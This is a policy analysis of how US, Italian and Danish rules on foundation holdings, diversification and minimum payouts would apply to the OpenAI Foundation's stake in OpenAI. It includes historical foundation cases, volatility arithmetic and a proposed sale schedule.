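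The limit rises to 35%, again minus insiders' holdings, if an outsider has effective control of the company. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 81-111* (1981) considered a foundation with 15% of the votes whose insiders had 20%. The foundation could keep its 15% if one outsider held the other 65%. If several unconnected people held that 65%, none of them had control, so the normal limit applied and the foundation could keep nothing.

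A foundation can also ignore the limit if it holds no more than 2% of the votes and 2% of the value of all the shares, counting any related foundations' holdings with its own. This exception matters most to founders who still own a lot of their company. If a founder with 60% of the votes gives a foundation 2% of the company, the foundation can keep all of it, but if the gift is 3%, the foundation must dispose of the entire 3%.

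In the regulation's worked example, a company has 100 voting shares, of which the foundation holds 30 and its insiders hold 10. The foundation may keep 20 − 10 = 10 shares, so its other 20 are excess. If each share is worth $10 million, the excess is worth $200 million. The 35% exception does not apply because the foundation and its insiders together hold 40%.

The foundation owes 10% of the excess, or $20 million, for each tax year. If it still has the excess when the tax authorities assess that tax or send formal notice of it, it owes a further 200%, or $400 million. According to the IRS's *Taxes on excess business holdings*, the authorities will cancel the larger tax if the foundation disposes of the whole excess within a correction period. No foundation would rationally pay twice the value of the excess to keep it, so in practice the larger tax forces a sale.

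A foundation that receives the shares as a gift or bequest has five years to dispose of the excess. The IRS can allow five more for an unusually large gift of diverse or complex holdings, if the foundation has tried hard to sell and could have sold only well below market value. The foundation must also send its plan for disposing of the excess to the state's attorney general. The IRS's *IRC Section 4943(c)(7), Extension of period to dispose of certain assets* describes a foundation that got the extension after inheriting an entire company of shops and warehouses.

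### What the limit would demand of OpenAI

If the OpenAI Foundation became a private foundation, the regulation's way of counting votes would probably make the Class N stock unlawful but allow the 26% stake, even though that stake is above the 20% limit.

Only holders of Class N stock elect directors, so the Foundation would hold about 100% of the voting stock, five times the limit. Holders of ordinary shares can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but the regulation refers to votes "for the election of directors", so the ordinary shares would presumably count as nonvoting stock. Insiders would then hold no voting stock, so the Foundation could keep its ordinary shares without limit. It could also keep its warrant, because rights to acquire stock do not count as equity until the holder exercises them.

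The limit would therefore end the Foundation's control of the company but let it keep its money. On a company board of nine, the Foundation could choose only one director, since two would be 22% of the board and exceed the limit. If an outsider had effective control of the company, the Foundation could choose three.

Somebody else would have to choose the rest. If the ordinary shareholders did, their shares would become voting stock, and the Foundation's 26% stake would be too large. It would have to dispose of at least six percentage points, worth about $51 billion at the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, and more if its insiders held shares.

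It could avoid that sale by giving the votes to an independent trust. Ezel's *Private Letter Ruling 201737003* summarises a 2017 case in which a foundation held nonvoting shares and no more than 20% of the votes for directors, while an unrelated trust held the remaining votes. The tax authorities accepted the arrangement, though such a ruling binds them only in their treatment of the taxpayer who requested it. OpenAI's structure would then be rather like Anthropic's, with control and wealth held separately. Under the 2025 memorandum, OpenAI would also have to give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before narrowing the Foundation's rights.

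The size of the tax would be hard to predict because it depends on the value of the excess, and Class N stock has no market price. Suppose the power to choose the board is worth 5% of an $852 billion company. The excess would be four fifths of that, or about $34 billion, so the first tax would be $3.4 billion a year and the second $68 billion. The deadline is also unclear. The Foundation received its shares in exchange for older rights, and lawyers would have to settle whether that was a purchase. If it was, the Foundation would get no five-year period. If it wasn't, and the period ran from the restructuring, the Foundation would have until October 2030.

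OpenAI could reply that the limit does not apply to it. The IRS's *Foundation and Similar Excise Taxes* (1977) confines the rule to businesses "not substantially related" to the charity's purposes, and needing the income does not make a business related. The Foundation and the company have the same stated mission, and a charity that exists to make AGI go well has an unusually good case that running an AI company is part of its work. But the company mostly sells software, and on matters other than safety and security its directors have to weigh the mission against investors' returns. Bret Taylor's description of the nonprofit at trial as a "grantmaking organization" would also weaken OpenAI's argument.

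A narrower version of the argument looks stronger. Section 4943 also exempts program-related investments, which a foundation makes mainly for a charitable purpose and without any significant aim of earning money. The ordinary shares clearly fail that test, since the Foundation relies on them to pay for grants. Class N stock might pass if it carries only governance rights. No court or tax ruling appears to have addressed a similar case.

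### The exception for Newman's Own

When the actor Paul Newman died in 2008, he left his food company, Newman's Own, to his foundation. The company already gave its profits to charity, but section 4943 of the Internal Revenue Code would have forced the foundation to sell it. In February 2018, months before the extended deadline for the sale, Congress added section 4943(g), which lets a private foundation own an entire business under strict conditions.

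| Condition | Would OpenAI meet it? |
|---|---|
| The foundation holds all the voting stock throughout the year | Probably, if only Class N stock counts as voting |
| It acquired all its interests other than by purchase | Uncertain, because it exchanged older rights for them |
| The business pays all its net operating income to the foundation within 120 days of the year's end | No, once it makes a profit |
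| No large donor, or relative of one, is a director, officer, employee or contractor of the business | Depends on who the large donors were |
| The business has no outstanding loan to a large donor or a relative of one | Not publicly known |
| Most of the foundation's directors are neither directors or officers of the business nor relatives of a large donor | No |

The condition on profits is the one OpenAI could never accept. The business may first deduct its costs, taxes and a reasonable reserve, so an unprofitable company would owe nothing. But a profitable OpenAI would have to pay everything that remained to the Foundation, leaving no share for Microsoft, employees and other investors. Exercising the warrant later would break the condition on purchases, because OpenAI describes it as a right to buy shares at a set price.

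OpenAI fails the board condition because it needs six qualifying directors and has only two, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano. Their role as observers on the company's board does not disqualify them.

Congress required this separation even when a foundation owns the whole business and collects all the profit. In that case, a director who serves on both boards has no outside investors to please. OpenAI's shared directors do, so the argument for separation is stronger for OpenAI. Of the conditions OpenAI clearly fails, this is the only one it could meet without taking anything from its investors.

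### The American duty to diversify

Section 4943 does very little to limit how concentrated a private foundation's investments are. A foundation could put all its money into one company and still comply, as long as it owned only a small share of that company. The 2% exception alone covers a holding of about $17 billion in a company worth $852 billion.

State law deals with concentrated holdings through the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act (UPMIFA), a 2006 model law. Every state except Pennsylvania has adopted a version of it, including Delaware and California. Unlike section 4943, it covers public charities.

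UPMIFA sets no percentage limit on holdings in one company. A charity must diversify the investments in a fund unless it reasonably decides that, because of special circumstances, the fund's purposes are better served without diversification. It must decide within a reasonable time whether to keep or sell property it receives. In deciding, it should consider whether an asset has a special relationship to its charitable purposes. A donor's instructions in the gift document can override the duty to diversify, for example by requiring the charity to keep a family company.

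The duty to diversify is flexible enough to suit a university that has just inherited a ranch, but it also leaves a board considerable room to justify what it already wants to do. A board that deliberates carefully and records its reasons will usually be hard to challenge, even if it keeps everything in one stock.

The OpenAI Foundation has fewer of the usual reasons than most foundations to keep a large holding in one company. Its shares came from a restructuring, so no donor told it to keep them. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation does not need the shares for control either. They belong to the coalition that opposed the restructuring and raise the point as a warning to investors, but it is at least as useful to anyone who wants the Foundation to diversify.

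The Foundation's ordinary shares slightly protect the company's directors from removal by other investors. Those investors now need the votes of about 90% of their combined stock to remove directors. That would fall to about 77% if the Foundation sold half its stake, and to two thirds if it sold everything. Because there are other limits on such removals, this protection is only a modest reason to keep some shares and gives the Foundation little reason to keep them all.

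OpenAI could also argue that the duty to diversify does not apply to its holdings, because UPMIFA excludes assets that a charity holds primarily to accomplish its purpose rather than as investments. The exclusion fits Class N stock well, but it is a poor fit for shares that the Foundation intends to spend on curing diseases.

Section 4944 also taxes a private foundation on investments that endanger its charitable purposes. Each year, the foundation owes 10% of the amount invested, and managers who knew of the danger owe the same percentage, up to $10,000 per investment. Because the tax applies to making an investment, it covers a foundation that puts its endowment into one stock much more clearly than one that received the stock and kept it.

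### Italy's one-third cap

Italy has the clearest example of a numerical concentration limit. Its banking foundations began with most of their wealth in the banks they came from, and the one in Siena lost most of its fortune when its bank, Monte dei Paschi, collapsed. In April 2015 the finance ministry (MEF) and the foundations' association (ACRI) signed an agreement, the *Protocollo di Intesa*. The foundations promised to write its terms into their statutes, and the ministry checks whether they comply.

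No foundation may have more than a third of its total assets, at fair value, in a single issuer. A company and the rest of its group count as one issuer, and the limit covers every kind of claim on them, including bonds and shares. The largest holding's value is averaged over six months so that a brief jump in the share price does not force a sale. Foundations that were over the limit in 2015 had three years to reduce listed holdings and five to reduce unlisted ones.

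The OpenAI Foundation would be far over such a cap. One third of $167 billion is about $56 billion, so the foundation would have to convert $111 billion of its OpenAI interests into other assets, or about $22 billion a year over five years. The warrant would presumably count toward the Italian limit, although it does not count under section 4943.

To comply, a foundation needs $2 of other assets for every $1 in the company, so it must keep most of the proceeds when it sells stock. If the Foundation sold $111 billion of OpenAI stock and granted all of it to charities, its remaining $56 billion would still be entirely in OpenAI. Some critics want the Foundation both to diversify and to give faster, but any proceeds it gives away are no longer available for diversifying.

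The cap is also hard to keep to when the company grows fast. Suppose a foundation has a third of its assets in one AI company, and those shares double in value while its other assets stay flat. The company now makes up half of its assets, and the foundation has to sell again. The 2015 agreement gave foundations six months to see whether such a rise would last before they had to draw up a plan.

On 28 October 2025, by coincidence the day OpenAI completed its restructuring, the two sides loosened these terms in MEF and ACRI's *Addendum al Protocollo di Intesa* (2025). A foundation above the cap can now multiply its exposure by a coefficient before comparing it with the limit:

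| Issuer | Coefficient | Effective cap |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of Italy, the state lender Cassa Depositi e Prestiti, and well-capitalised banks under enhanced supervision | 0.75 | about 44% |
| Other well-capitalised banks with a credit rating at least as good as Italy's | 0.85 | about 39% |
| Other companies with such a rating | 0.85 | about 39% |

A foundation that uses a coefficient must check twice a year that it still qualifies, and in most cases it cannot increase its exposure to the issuer. A foundation that remains above the cap has three years to get below it. If rising market prices push a foundation above the cap, it can now monitor the price for 12 months and then take up to 24 more months to get back below the cap.

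The longer periods are sensible because they make forced sales at bad prices less likely. The coefficients are harder to defend, because credit ratings and bank capital ratios indicate whether a company will pay its debts. A foundation that owns shares can lose half its money even if the company pays all its debts on time.

Italy also forbids banking foundations to control a bank, so the OpenAI Foundation would break both halves of the Italian system.

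### Why Denmark permits permanent control

Danish law lets a foundation control a company forever and caps neither its stake in the company nor the share of its assets held there. This is because owning and developing the company may be one of a Danish industrial foundation's purposes, alongside giving money away. Selling the company to reduce risk could then defeat the founder's aim, and many foundations' charters require them to keep control. The Carlsberg Foundation, for instance, must keep a majority of the votes in the brewer, though it can own much less than half of the shares. American tax law, by contrast, normally treats a business as something a charity holds to raise money, and treats control of it as a source of temptation.

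Denmark also deals differently with the abuse that worried Congress in 1969. Its law lets a foundation control a company but makes it difficult for a family to use the foundation as a front. The founder must give up the shares permanently, and the founder and close relatives cannot make up a majority of the board without the regulator's consent. Supporters add that a permanent owner protects a company from takeovers and lets it plan for decades, which matters in a business like drug development.

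The drawback is that a foundation can stay tied to a declining company for a very long time. Danish charities openly accept this risk, which their beneficiaries bear.

Denmark's example reasonably supports OpenAI's case for keeping the Class N stock, because the purpose of permanent control is to protect a mission for decades. The case for keeping the ordinary shares is much weaker, because a typical Danish foundation needs its ordinary shares for their votes and the OpenAI Foundation does not. Critics quoted by The Chronicle of Philanthropy also say that the Novo Nordisk Foundation combines its control with established norms of transparency and large, predictable annual grants.

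## Whether and how fast to sell the company's shares

American law leaves the OpenAI Foundation largely free to keep its ordinary shares in OpenAI or to sell them. The financial case for selling most of them is strong. One company's shares are far riskier than a broad fund, and investors generally earn nothing extra for a risk they could have avoided by diversifying. It is harder to say how fast a charity can sell such a large stake and who should set the pace.

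### How volatility lowers growth

If an investment gains 50% one year and loses 50% the next, its average return is zero, but $100 has become $75. A standard approximation for this effect is

*g* ≈ *m* − *σ*²/2

where *g* is the compound growth rate, *m* is the average yearly return and *σ* is the volatility, or the standard deviation of yearly returns.

A single technology stock can easily have a volatility of 50% a year, while 15% is typical of a broad stock fund. At those levels, volatility reduces the stock's compound growth by 12.5 percentage points a year and the fund's by 1.1 points, so the stock needs an average return about 11.4 points higher than the fund's to grow as fast.

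If the fund and the stock both return 10% a year on average, the fund typically grows by about 8.9% a year and the stock shrinks by 2.5%. Over 20 years, $1 billion typically becomes about $5.5 billion in the fund and $600 million in the stock.

These are median outcomes. The average outcome is $6.7 billion for both, but the stock's average depends on a few enormous successes, and the stock would exceed that figure only about one time in seven. A charity that could use every extra dollar equally well might reasonably ignore the median and accept the risk.

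The OpenAI Foundation is probably too rich for that. In *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, a pre-restructuring interview with the UCLA nonprofit lawyer, host Rob Wiblin observed that foundations trying to influence AI struggle to give away more than a few billion dollars. If the Foundation's second $100 billion would do less good than its first, losing half its wealth would hurt more than gaining the same amount would help.

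A partial sale brings most of the benefit. The figures in the table are for an owner who restores the same mix every year and a correlation of 0.5 between the stock and the fund, which means they often move together but not closely.

| Share of assets in the company | Volatility of the whole portfolio | Growth lost each year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 12.5 points |
| 50% | 29% | 4.3 points |
| One third (Italy's cap) | 23% | 2.7 points |
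| None | 15% | 1.1 points |

Selling half of the shares recovers 8.2 of the 11.4 points that selling all of them would. The Foundation could therefore keep a large stake in OpenAI and still avoid most of the loss.

### How often single companies collapse

*Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?* (Hendrik Bessembinder, 2018) covers about 26,000 stocks that traded in the United States between 1926 and 2016. Only 42.6% of them earned more over their lifetimes than one-month Treasury bills, and the most common result was a loss of 100%. The best 4% of companies accounted for all the wealth that the stock market created beyond what those bills would have earned.

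JPMorgan's Michael Cembalest found in *The Agony and the Ecstasy* (2014) that, since 1980, about 40% of the stocks in a broad American index had fallen at least 70% from their peak and never recovered much of the loss.

A company's size gives its shareholders only limited protection. OpenAI's defenders can object that these samples include thousands of small, weak companies, while OpenAI had annualised revenue of about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. But Cisco, which made the equipment that ran the internet, was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000, and its shares then lost more than 80% of their value by 2002. They took about 25 years to return to their peak, although the internet grew as much as Cisco's investors had hoped.

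OpenAI's valuation also assumes a lot of growth. EconoTimes reported that the company's revenue did not grow in the two months to the end of November, and that its results for the quarter were running nearly 20% below its own projections. Altman has said that the shares will probably be very volatile once the company goes public. Asked what would happen if OpenAI missed its profit targets and the price fell, he replied, "Then it falls. Maybe it falls a lot, I don't know" (Dina 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*). That attitude is healthy in the head of a company with a mission, but a charity with nearly all its money in the shares should take his answer as a warning.

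### Whether selling would make the Foundation a better supervisor

A charity that gets most of its money from one company may hesitate to restrain it. If the Foundation sold three quarters of its shares, a cautious decision that would now cost it $2 billion on paper would cost only $500 million. Directors may consider only the mission in safety decisions, so the size of the loss should not matter. But outsiders can hardly check whether directors follow this rule, and a smaller stake would reduce the temptation to break it.

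Money outside OpenAI would also help the Foundation in a dispute with the company. Chan Loui said the old nonprofit had about $19 million in the bank, while the business was worth $157 billion. When employees threatened to leave in November 2023, they put the value of everything the nonprofit had at risk. A foundation with $50 billion in other assets could pay for its own engineers and lawyers, and would still be rich if OpenAI's staff quit.

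Selling also creates a temptation, because a seller wants a high price on the day of the sale. If the Foundation planned to sell $10 billion of stock in March, its directors would have a reason to put off announcing a safety problem until April. Many small sales on fixed dates would weaken that incentive, because the price on any one date would matter little.

### Foundations that held on and foundations that sold

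| Foundation | What it did with its company's shares | Approximate assets |
|---|---|---|
| Monte dei Paschi di Siena | Fought to keep control of its bank | More than €5 billion in 2010, under €1 billion in 2013 |
| David and Lucile Packard | Kept most of its Hewlett-Packard and Agilent stock | $13 billion at the end of 1999, $5 billion at the end of 2002 |
| Lilly Endowment | Kept most of its stock in the drugmaker Eli Lilly | $15 billion in 2000, under $6 billion in 2008, $80 billion in 2024 |
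| Wellcome Trust | Sold its drug company in stages from 1986 to 1995 | £1 billion in 1986, £37 billion in 2024 |

The foundation in Siena made the worst mistakes. In 2007 its bank, Monte dei Paschi, agreed to pay €9 billion for a rival, Antonveneta, just before the financial crisis. The bank then had to raise new capital, and the foundation bought its part of the new shares to keep its voting power from shrinking. It put in billions of euros in 2008 and borrowed to buy more in 2011. Local governments, which appointed most of the foundation's governing body, wanted the bank to stay under Sienese control. By 2014 the foundation had sold nearly all its shares, mostly at very low prices, to repay its lenders.

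The OpenAI Foundation does not need that kind of spending to keep control of OpenAI. If OpenAI issues new ordinary shares, the Foundation's 26% stake shrinks, but its Class N stock still lets it choose the board. The Siena case is therefore a weak guide to how the Foundation might lose its money, though it is a very good example of how attached a charity can become to its company.

The Packard Foundation suffered a more ordinary loss when technology shares crashed, because most of its wealth was in Hewlett-Packard and Agilent, the instrument maker that Hewlett-Packard had spun off. The foundation cut its grants by more than half and laid off much of its staff. American shares as a whole lost about 38% over the same three years, so a diversified Packard Foundation would also have lost money, but considerably less.

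The Packard Foundation was willing to oppose Hewlett-Packard's managers even though it owned about a tenth of the company's shares. It expected the company's merger with the computer maker Compaq to reduce the value of those shares, so it opposed the deal, which other shareholders narrowly approved in 2002. It is easier for a charity to resist a company's managers when doing so protects its wealth than when putting safety first would reduce it.

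The Lilly Endowment is the best example for foundations that want to hold their shares. It kept most of its Eli Lilly stock through a long decline, and demand for diabetes and weight-loss drugs then made it one of America's largest private foundations. But by 2008 it had lost more than 60% of its assets in eight years, and holding looked like a serious mistake. A foundation that plans to hold for the long run needs grantees that can survive a decade of similar losses.

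The Wellcome Trust's experience shows that a foundation can sell its company gradually without ruining itself or the company. The trust owned all of the Wellcome drug company until 1986, when it sold about a quarter of the shares to the public. It raised more than £2 billion from another sale in 1992 and sold the rest to Glaxo in 1995. Selling in stages let it gain from much of the company's growth over those nine years. The trust's later success also depended heavily on what it bought with the proceeds, so that success doesn't prove that selling was the better choice.

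California's health insurers are a closer parallel to OpenAI because they also turned from nonprofits into businesses. When Blue Cross of California converted in 1996, a new charity, the California HealthCare Foundation, received most of the stock in WellPoint, its for-profit successor. The charity sold down the stock over the following years and passed most of the proceeds to another new foundation, the California Endowment. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, California's conversion foundations were governed separately from the companies that produced their wealth.

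Famous cases like these are a biased sample. People write about foundations that became enormous or lost a fortune, but rarely about those whose company slowly became mediocre. The Lilly Endowment is well known partly because the company whose shares it held did so well. Bessembinder's data on 26,000 stocks are better evidence about the likely financial result, while the cases are more useful for showing how boards behave.

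### What the Foundation would give up by selling

The California Attorney General's memorandum ties control of OpenAI to the Class N stock, which weakens the most common objection to selling shares, that the Foundation might lose control. The memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up that stock, and it does not require notice before a sale of ordinary shares.

The Foundation's ordinary shares still make it slightly harder for other investors to remove the company's directors. They might also be the only votes the Foundation had left if the company ever persuaded it to give up its Class N powers. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that those powers will survive a stock market listing. The Foundation should settle whether they will before it sells many of its shares.

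A large seller can also depress the price. If selling $20 billion of stock pushed the price down by 5%, the Foundation would receive $1 billion less for those shares and lose about $6 billion on paper on its remaining $120 billion of stock. The price would probably recover if buyers had only needed time to absorb the shares. The drop could last longer if buyers suspected the Foundation knew something bad, and they quite likely would, because nine of its directors also run the company. If the Foundation announced its sales years in advance, investors could infer almost nothing from each sale about what the directors currently knew.

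Sales by the Foundation could also make it harder for OpenAI to raise money, which it has repeatedly needed to do, because an investor who buys shares from the Foundation may buy fewer new ones from OpenAI. Directors who sit on both boards therefore have a conflict over timing, since a month that suits the Foundation may be a bad one for OpenAI's next funding round.

The Foundation would also lose future growth on any shares it sold. Its stake rose from $130 billion at the restructuring to nearly $200 billion in September 2026, by Not For Private Gain's figure. If it had sold half at the restructuring price, it would have missed about $35 billion of that gain, less anything it earned on the proceeds. Critics of diversification can point to missed gains like this whenever a company does well.

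A rising price does not show that the shares are still cheap. The investors who valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 had already taken its prospects into account. The Foundation would need good reason to expect much higher returns than they did, enough to make up for the 11.4 percentage points a year lost to volatility. If its directors' reason is secret research results, those results are inside information, and securities law restricts how the directors can use them.

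### Mission hedging

One argument for keeping the shares is that a charity may want to own companies whose profits rise when the problem it fights gets worse. A climate charity with oil shares, for example, would have more to spend if the world burned more oil. Brigitte Roth Tran, a Federal Reserve economist, argues for this strategy, called mission hedging, in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017).

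The mathematics is simple. The good a charity can expect to do equals

average money × average good per dollar + the covariance of the two.

The covariance is positive if the charity tends to be richer when each dollar matters more. This could give a foundation worried about AI a reason to hold AI shares, because rapid progress might raise both the share price and the danger from AI.

Suppose the Foundation's shares are equally likely to be worth $200 billion or $50 billion, while a diversified fund would be worth $125 billion either way. Suppose also that a grant does three times as much good in the more dangerous case. If that is the case where OpenAI booms, keeping the shares does as much good on average as $325 billion of grants made in the less dangerous case, compared with $250 billion for the fund. If it is the case where OpenAI slumps, the figure for the fund is still $250 billion,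 but the figure for the shares is only $175 billion.

Whether OpenAI's shares work as a mission hedge therefore depends on whether the more likely dangers would raise or lower their price, and they could easily lower it. A serious accident with one of OpenAI's models would create an urgent need for safety grants and probably sharply lower the share price. A reckless rival might overtake OpenAI, which would also raise the danger and lower the price. A broad set of AI companies and chipmakers would be a much better hedge, because it would make money if any of them succeeded, but the Foundation would have to sell OpenAI stock to buy it.

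The argument also depends on money still being useful when the shares pay off. Wiblin makes a strong case in the interview that it may not be. He argues that by the time OpenAI is a mature public company, the technology will be much harder to guide and people will be spending far more money to influence it. A hedge is of little use to a safety programme if it pays out after the important decisions have been made.

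Mission hedging fits the health programme somewhat better. If advanced AI makes medical research more productive, a grant for Alzheimer's disease may achieve more in years when OpenAI's shares are high. But shares in the same broad set of AI companies would provide most of that hedge.

The usual argument for mission hedging also assumes that the charity does not control the company, as when a climate charity owns a few oil shares. The Foundation controls OpenAI, so a large stake could affect its decisions about the danger it wants to hedge.

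### The campaign for diversification

Eyes on OpenAI, the coalition that opposed the restructuring, planned in January 2026 to press the Foundation to diversify in case the AI bubble burst. The coalition had more than 60 member organisations by then, including some that hope for grants. Their interest in the money does not weaken their argument, since a charity's potential beneficiaries are the people who lose if its money disappears.

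In the interview with Chan Loui, Wiblin argued that it would be "totally irresponsible" for the nonprofit to accept only shares that it could not sell for decades, because AI safety grants matter most now. Chan Loui agreed, and compared this to waiting for someone to die to collect a bequest. She thought a large cash payment was unrealistic because OpenAI was so short of cash, but she hoped for a mix of cash and equity, and suggested that the deal might require the company to pay the nonprofit some cash every year.

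Under the restructuring, the Foundation received shares and a warrant. OpenAI has not publicly disclosed any guarantee of cash. Taylor nonetheless described the restructuring as "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The shares can provide those resources only if the Foundation can sell them, borrow against them or collect dividends.

Wiblin pointed out that fields such as AI governance can grow only so fast, and that nobody can usefully hand out $10 billion at once. This is a good reason to limit how quickly the Foundation gives money away, but it has little bearing on how quickly it sells shares, because the Foundation could invest the proceeds elsewhere until it had good grants to make.

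There is no public sign that the Foundation has sold any shares or adopted a plan to diversify. In the Foundation's March 2026 update, Taylor promised at least $1 billion of spending over the next year and named Robert Kaiden as chief financial officer, but did not explain where the money would come from.

The Foundation began 2025 with only about $14 million, but in the eight months to December 2026 it paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). Ordinary donations are an unlikely source of this money, since Beaty reported that the nonprofit received only $4,433 in contributions in 2024. The Foundation may have sold shares, borrowed, or received cash from the company. It should disclose which, because a charity that depends on the company for its yearly cash is even less independent than one that only owns its stock.

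### A schedule for selling the stake

The Foundation may have no practical way to sell its rights to further shares before they pay out, so a realistic sale schedule covers only the $140.2 billion of equity in the $167 billion total.

OpenAI is still private, and Altman has ruled out a listing in 2026. Inside Philanthropy describes the Foundation's endowment as "a single, illiquid stake". OpenAI warns that sales it has not approved violate its transfer restrictions and may invalidate the shares. It is not publicly known whether the Foundation's shares carry the same restrictions.

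Shareholders in a large private company usually sell through a tender offer, in which the company arranges for investors to buy their shares at a set price. OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of stock in one such sale, at a valuation of $500 billion (*OpenAI employees cash out $6.6B in shares at $500B valuation*). If OpenAI arranged a sale of that size every year and the Foundation were the only seller, it would need 21 years to sell $140.2 billion at a steady price. Employees would want to sell too, but a third of one such offer would raise $2.2 billion, enough for more than two years of grants at the pace announced for 2026.

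The Foundation could also sell large blocks privately to pension funds or sovereign wealth funds, which would probably ask for a discount. On the earlier figures, a 10% discount costs less than the growth lost to volatility in one year, so waiting several years for a perfect price could easily cost more.

A listing would make selling much easier. The Foundation could include some of its shares in the initial offering. Existing holders usually then promise not to sell for about 180 days, a period called a lock-up. After the lock-up, US securities rules let a controlling shareholder sell up to 1% of the company's shares every three months without registering the sale, or more if trading is heavy. At 1% a quarter, the Foundation could sell its 26% in six and a half years. It could sell faster by registering larger offerings.

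The table compares three yearly rules, all at a steady share price.

| Yearly rule | Sold in the first year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the original shares | $14 billion | $70 billion | Nothing |
| 10% of the remaining shares | $14 billion | $83 billion | $49 billion |
| 20% of the remaining shares | $28 billion | $46 billion | $15 billion |

All three set a number of shares to sell rather than a sum of money to raise. A foundation that promised to sell $14 billion of stock every year would have to sell twice as many shares after the price halved. A minimum payout could have a similar effect if the Foundation had no other assets to spend.

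Selling 10% of the original shares each year looks like a sensible pace once OpenAI is public. That is 2.6% of the company a year, well within the 4% that the quarterly limit allows. Suppose the Foundation sold at this pace for five years at a steady price, kept the $70 billion in cash and made no grants from it. If OpenAI's shares then fell by 80%, the Foundation would have $84 billion, compared with $28 billion if it had never sold. If they tripled, it would have $280 billion instead of $421 billion. It is reasonable to accept a third less wealth if the shares triple in order to have three times as much if they fall by 80%.

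The Foundation would also need to choose its new investments carefully, because interest and dividends count against its status as a public charity, while gains on shares do not. It might therefore prefer companies that pay low dividends, or respond to the extra income by seeking many more public donations.

The shared directors should have as little say as possible over individual sales. They know about unreleased models and safety problems, and US law forbids selling shares on the basis of important secret information, even while a company is private. After a listing, the Foundation could adopt a trading plan under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b5-1. Under such a plan, the seller sets the amounts and dates, or a formula for them, while it has no inside information, and cannot influence the sales afterwards.

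Someone still has to design the selling plan. Adebayo Ogunlesi, a former investment banker, has the most relevant experience on the Foundation's board, but he also sits on the company's board and his firm invests in AI data centres. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano have no vote at the company, but they are AI researchers, and as observers they may hear the same confidential information as Ogunlesi. The best arrangement is probably for Kolter and Christiano to hire an investment adviser that gets no business from OpenAI, approve a schedule on its advice, and leave the selling to an outside manager. The plan should let the manager stop if the Foundation's Class N rights come under threat, because the ordinary shares could then matter for control. It should not let the manager stop because the share price has fallen, since a board that waits for the price to recover may end up holding the shares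 through the whole decline.

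## How a minimum payout is defined and calculated

A foundation could sell its shares on a sensible schedule and still keep all the proceeds, so some lawmakers also require a minimum payout. The OpenAI Foundation has no required minimum because it is a public charity. Section 4942 of the US tax code sets the minimum for private foundations and would apply to the OpenAI Foundation if it lost its public charity status. It is also the obvious model for an OpenAI payout rule.

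The details of section 4942 can change the amount a foundation must pay out by billions of dollars if it holds stock in a private AI company. The usual summary, "5% a year", is close enough for a foundation that holds cash and listed shares.

### From assets to an amount owed

Under the U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code § 4942* (2015), a foundation adds up the market value of everything it owns, leaving out assets that it uses directly for its charitable work. It subtracts any debt it took on to buy the assets that remain. The Internal Revenue Service's *§ 53.4942(a)–2* (2013) generally lets it subtract a further 1.5%, as an allowance for the cash it needs to pay ordinary bills. The required payout is then

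5% × (investment assets − debt − cash allowance) − taxes + money that comes back.

The taxes are mainly the 1.39% tax on investment income. Money that comes back includes returned grants and repaid charitable loans, because the foundation already received credit for paying them out.

Five percent of the OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion is $8.35 billion a year, or $8.22 billion after the cash allowance. Two arguments about what to count could lower that figure.

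The warrant makes up $26.8 billion of the total. The regulation leaves out some "future interests" until the foundation can take possession of the property. The standard example is a remainder, such as a house that passes to a charity when its occupant dies. A contractual right to buy shares is not much like that, but lawyers would have good reason to argue that the warrant is a future interest, because excluding it would reduce the required payout by $1.34 billion a year.

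The second argument could reduce the payout to almost nothing. Shares normally count in full, even if a foundation spends all the income from them on charity. *OpenAI基金会据悉持有价值1670亿美元股份* (2026), from the Chinese outlet STAR Market Daily, reports that a Foundation spokesperson said the shares will support its mission, but that would not help OpenAI under this rule. However, the regulation leaves out any stake in a "functionally related business". Its examples are a hotel and restaurant inside a historic village that a foundation runs for the public, and the advertising in a foundation's medical journal. OpenAI could argue that an AI company whose mission matches the Foundation's is also functionally related.

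As with the ownership limit, this argument is weak for the ordinary shares and stronger for the Class N stock. Anyone drafting a minimum payout for OpenAI should state that the ordinary shares count rather than leave the question to the regulation.

### What counts as payout

Grants to working charities count toward the minimum payout, and so do the reasonable running costs of charitable work, such as the salaries of people who select grants. A foundation can also count the price of a building or laboratory it will use for its purposes, and loans or investments it makes mainly for a charitable aim. It cannot count the cost of managing its investments.

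The salaries of engineers who check OpenAI's safety work for the Foundation would probably also count toward the minimum payout, since supervising the company is part of the Foundation's mission. The minimum would therefore give the Foundation no reason to spend less on oversight.

A gift to an organization that the foundation or its insiders control, or to most other private foundations, counts toward the minimum payout only if the recipient spends the money on charity by the end of the year following the year of the gift. This spending must be in addition to any minimum payout the recipient itself owes. Without this condition, two foundations could meet their minimum payouts by passing the same money back and forth.

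Congress put no such condition on gifts to donor-advised funds. The organisations that run these accounts are public charities, so a private foundation can count the full transfer towards its minimum payout on the day it makes it. The accounts themselves have no minimum payout. A foundation can therefore meet its minimum every year, keep advising on where the money should go, and leave it invested for decades. The foundation of Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has used such transfers for much of its payout in some years. The Biden administration proposed counting a transfer only if the money left the account by the end of the following year, but Congress did not adopt the proposal.

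There are some decent reasons to use these accounts, which can hide a donor's identity when a grant is sensitive and handle shares that a small charity could not sell. But if transfers to them count toward the minimum payout, the payout rate measures how fast money leaves the foundation, which may be much faster than it reaches anyone who needs it.

### Deadlines, carry-forwards and set-asides

A foundation must pay out each year's amount by the end of the following year. If its year is the calendar year, the payout for 2026 is due by 31 December 2027. Each payment goes first towards anything unpaid from the previous year, then towards the current year. Any surplus reduces the amounts due over the next five years, so a foundation that owes $8 billion and pays $12 billion can pay $4 billion less during that time. Carrying a surplus forward is useful for a charity that may suddenly need to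 spend heavily, for example after a serious AI accident.

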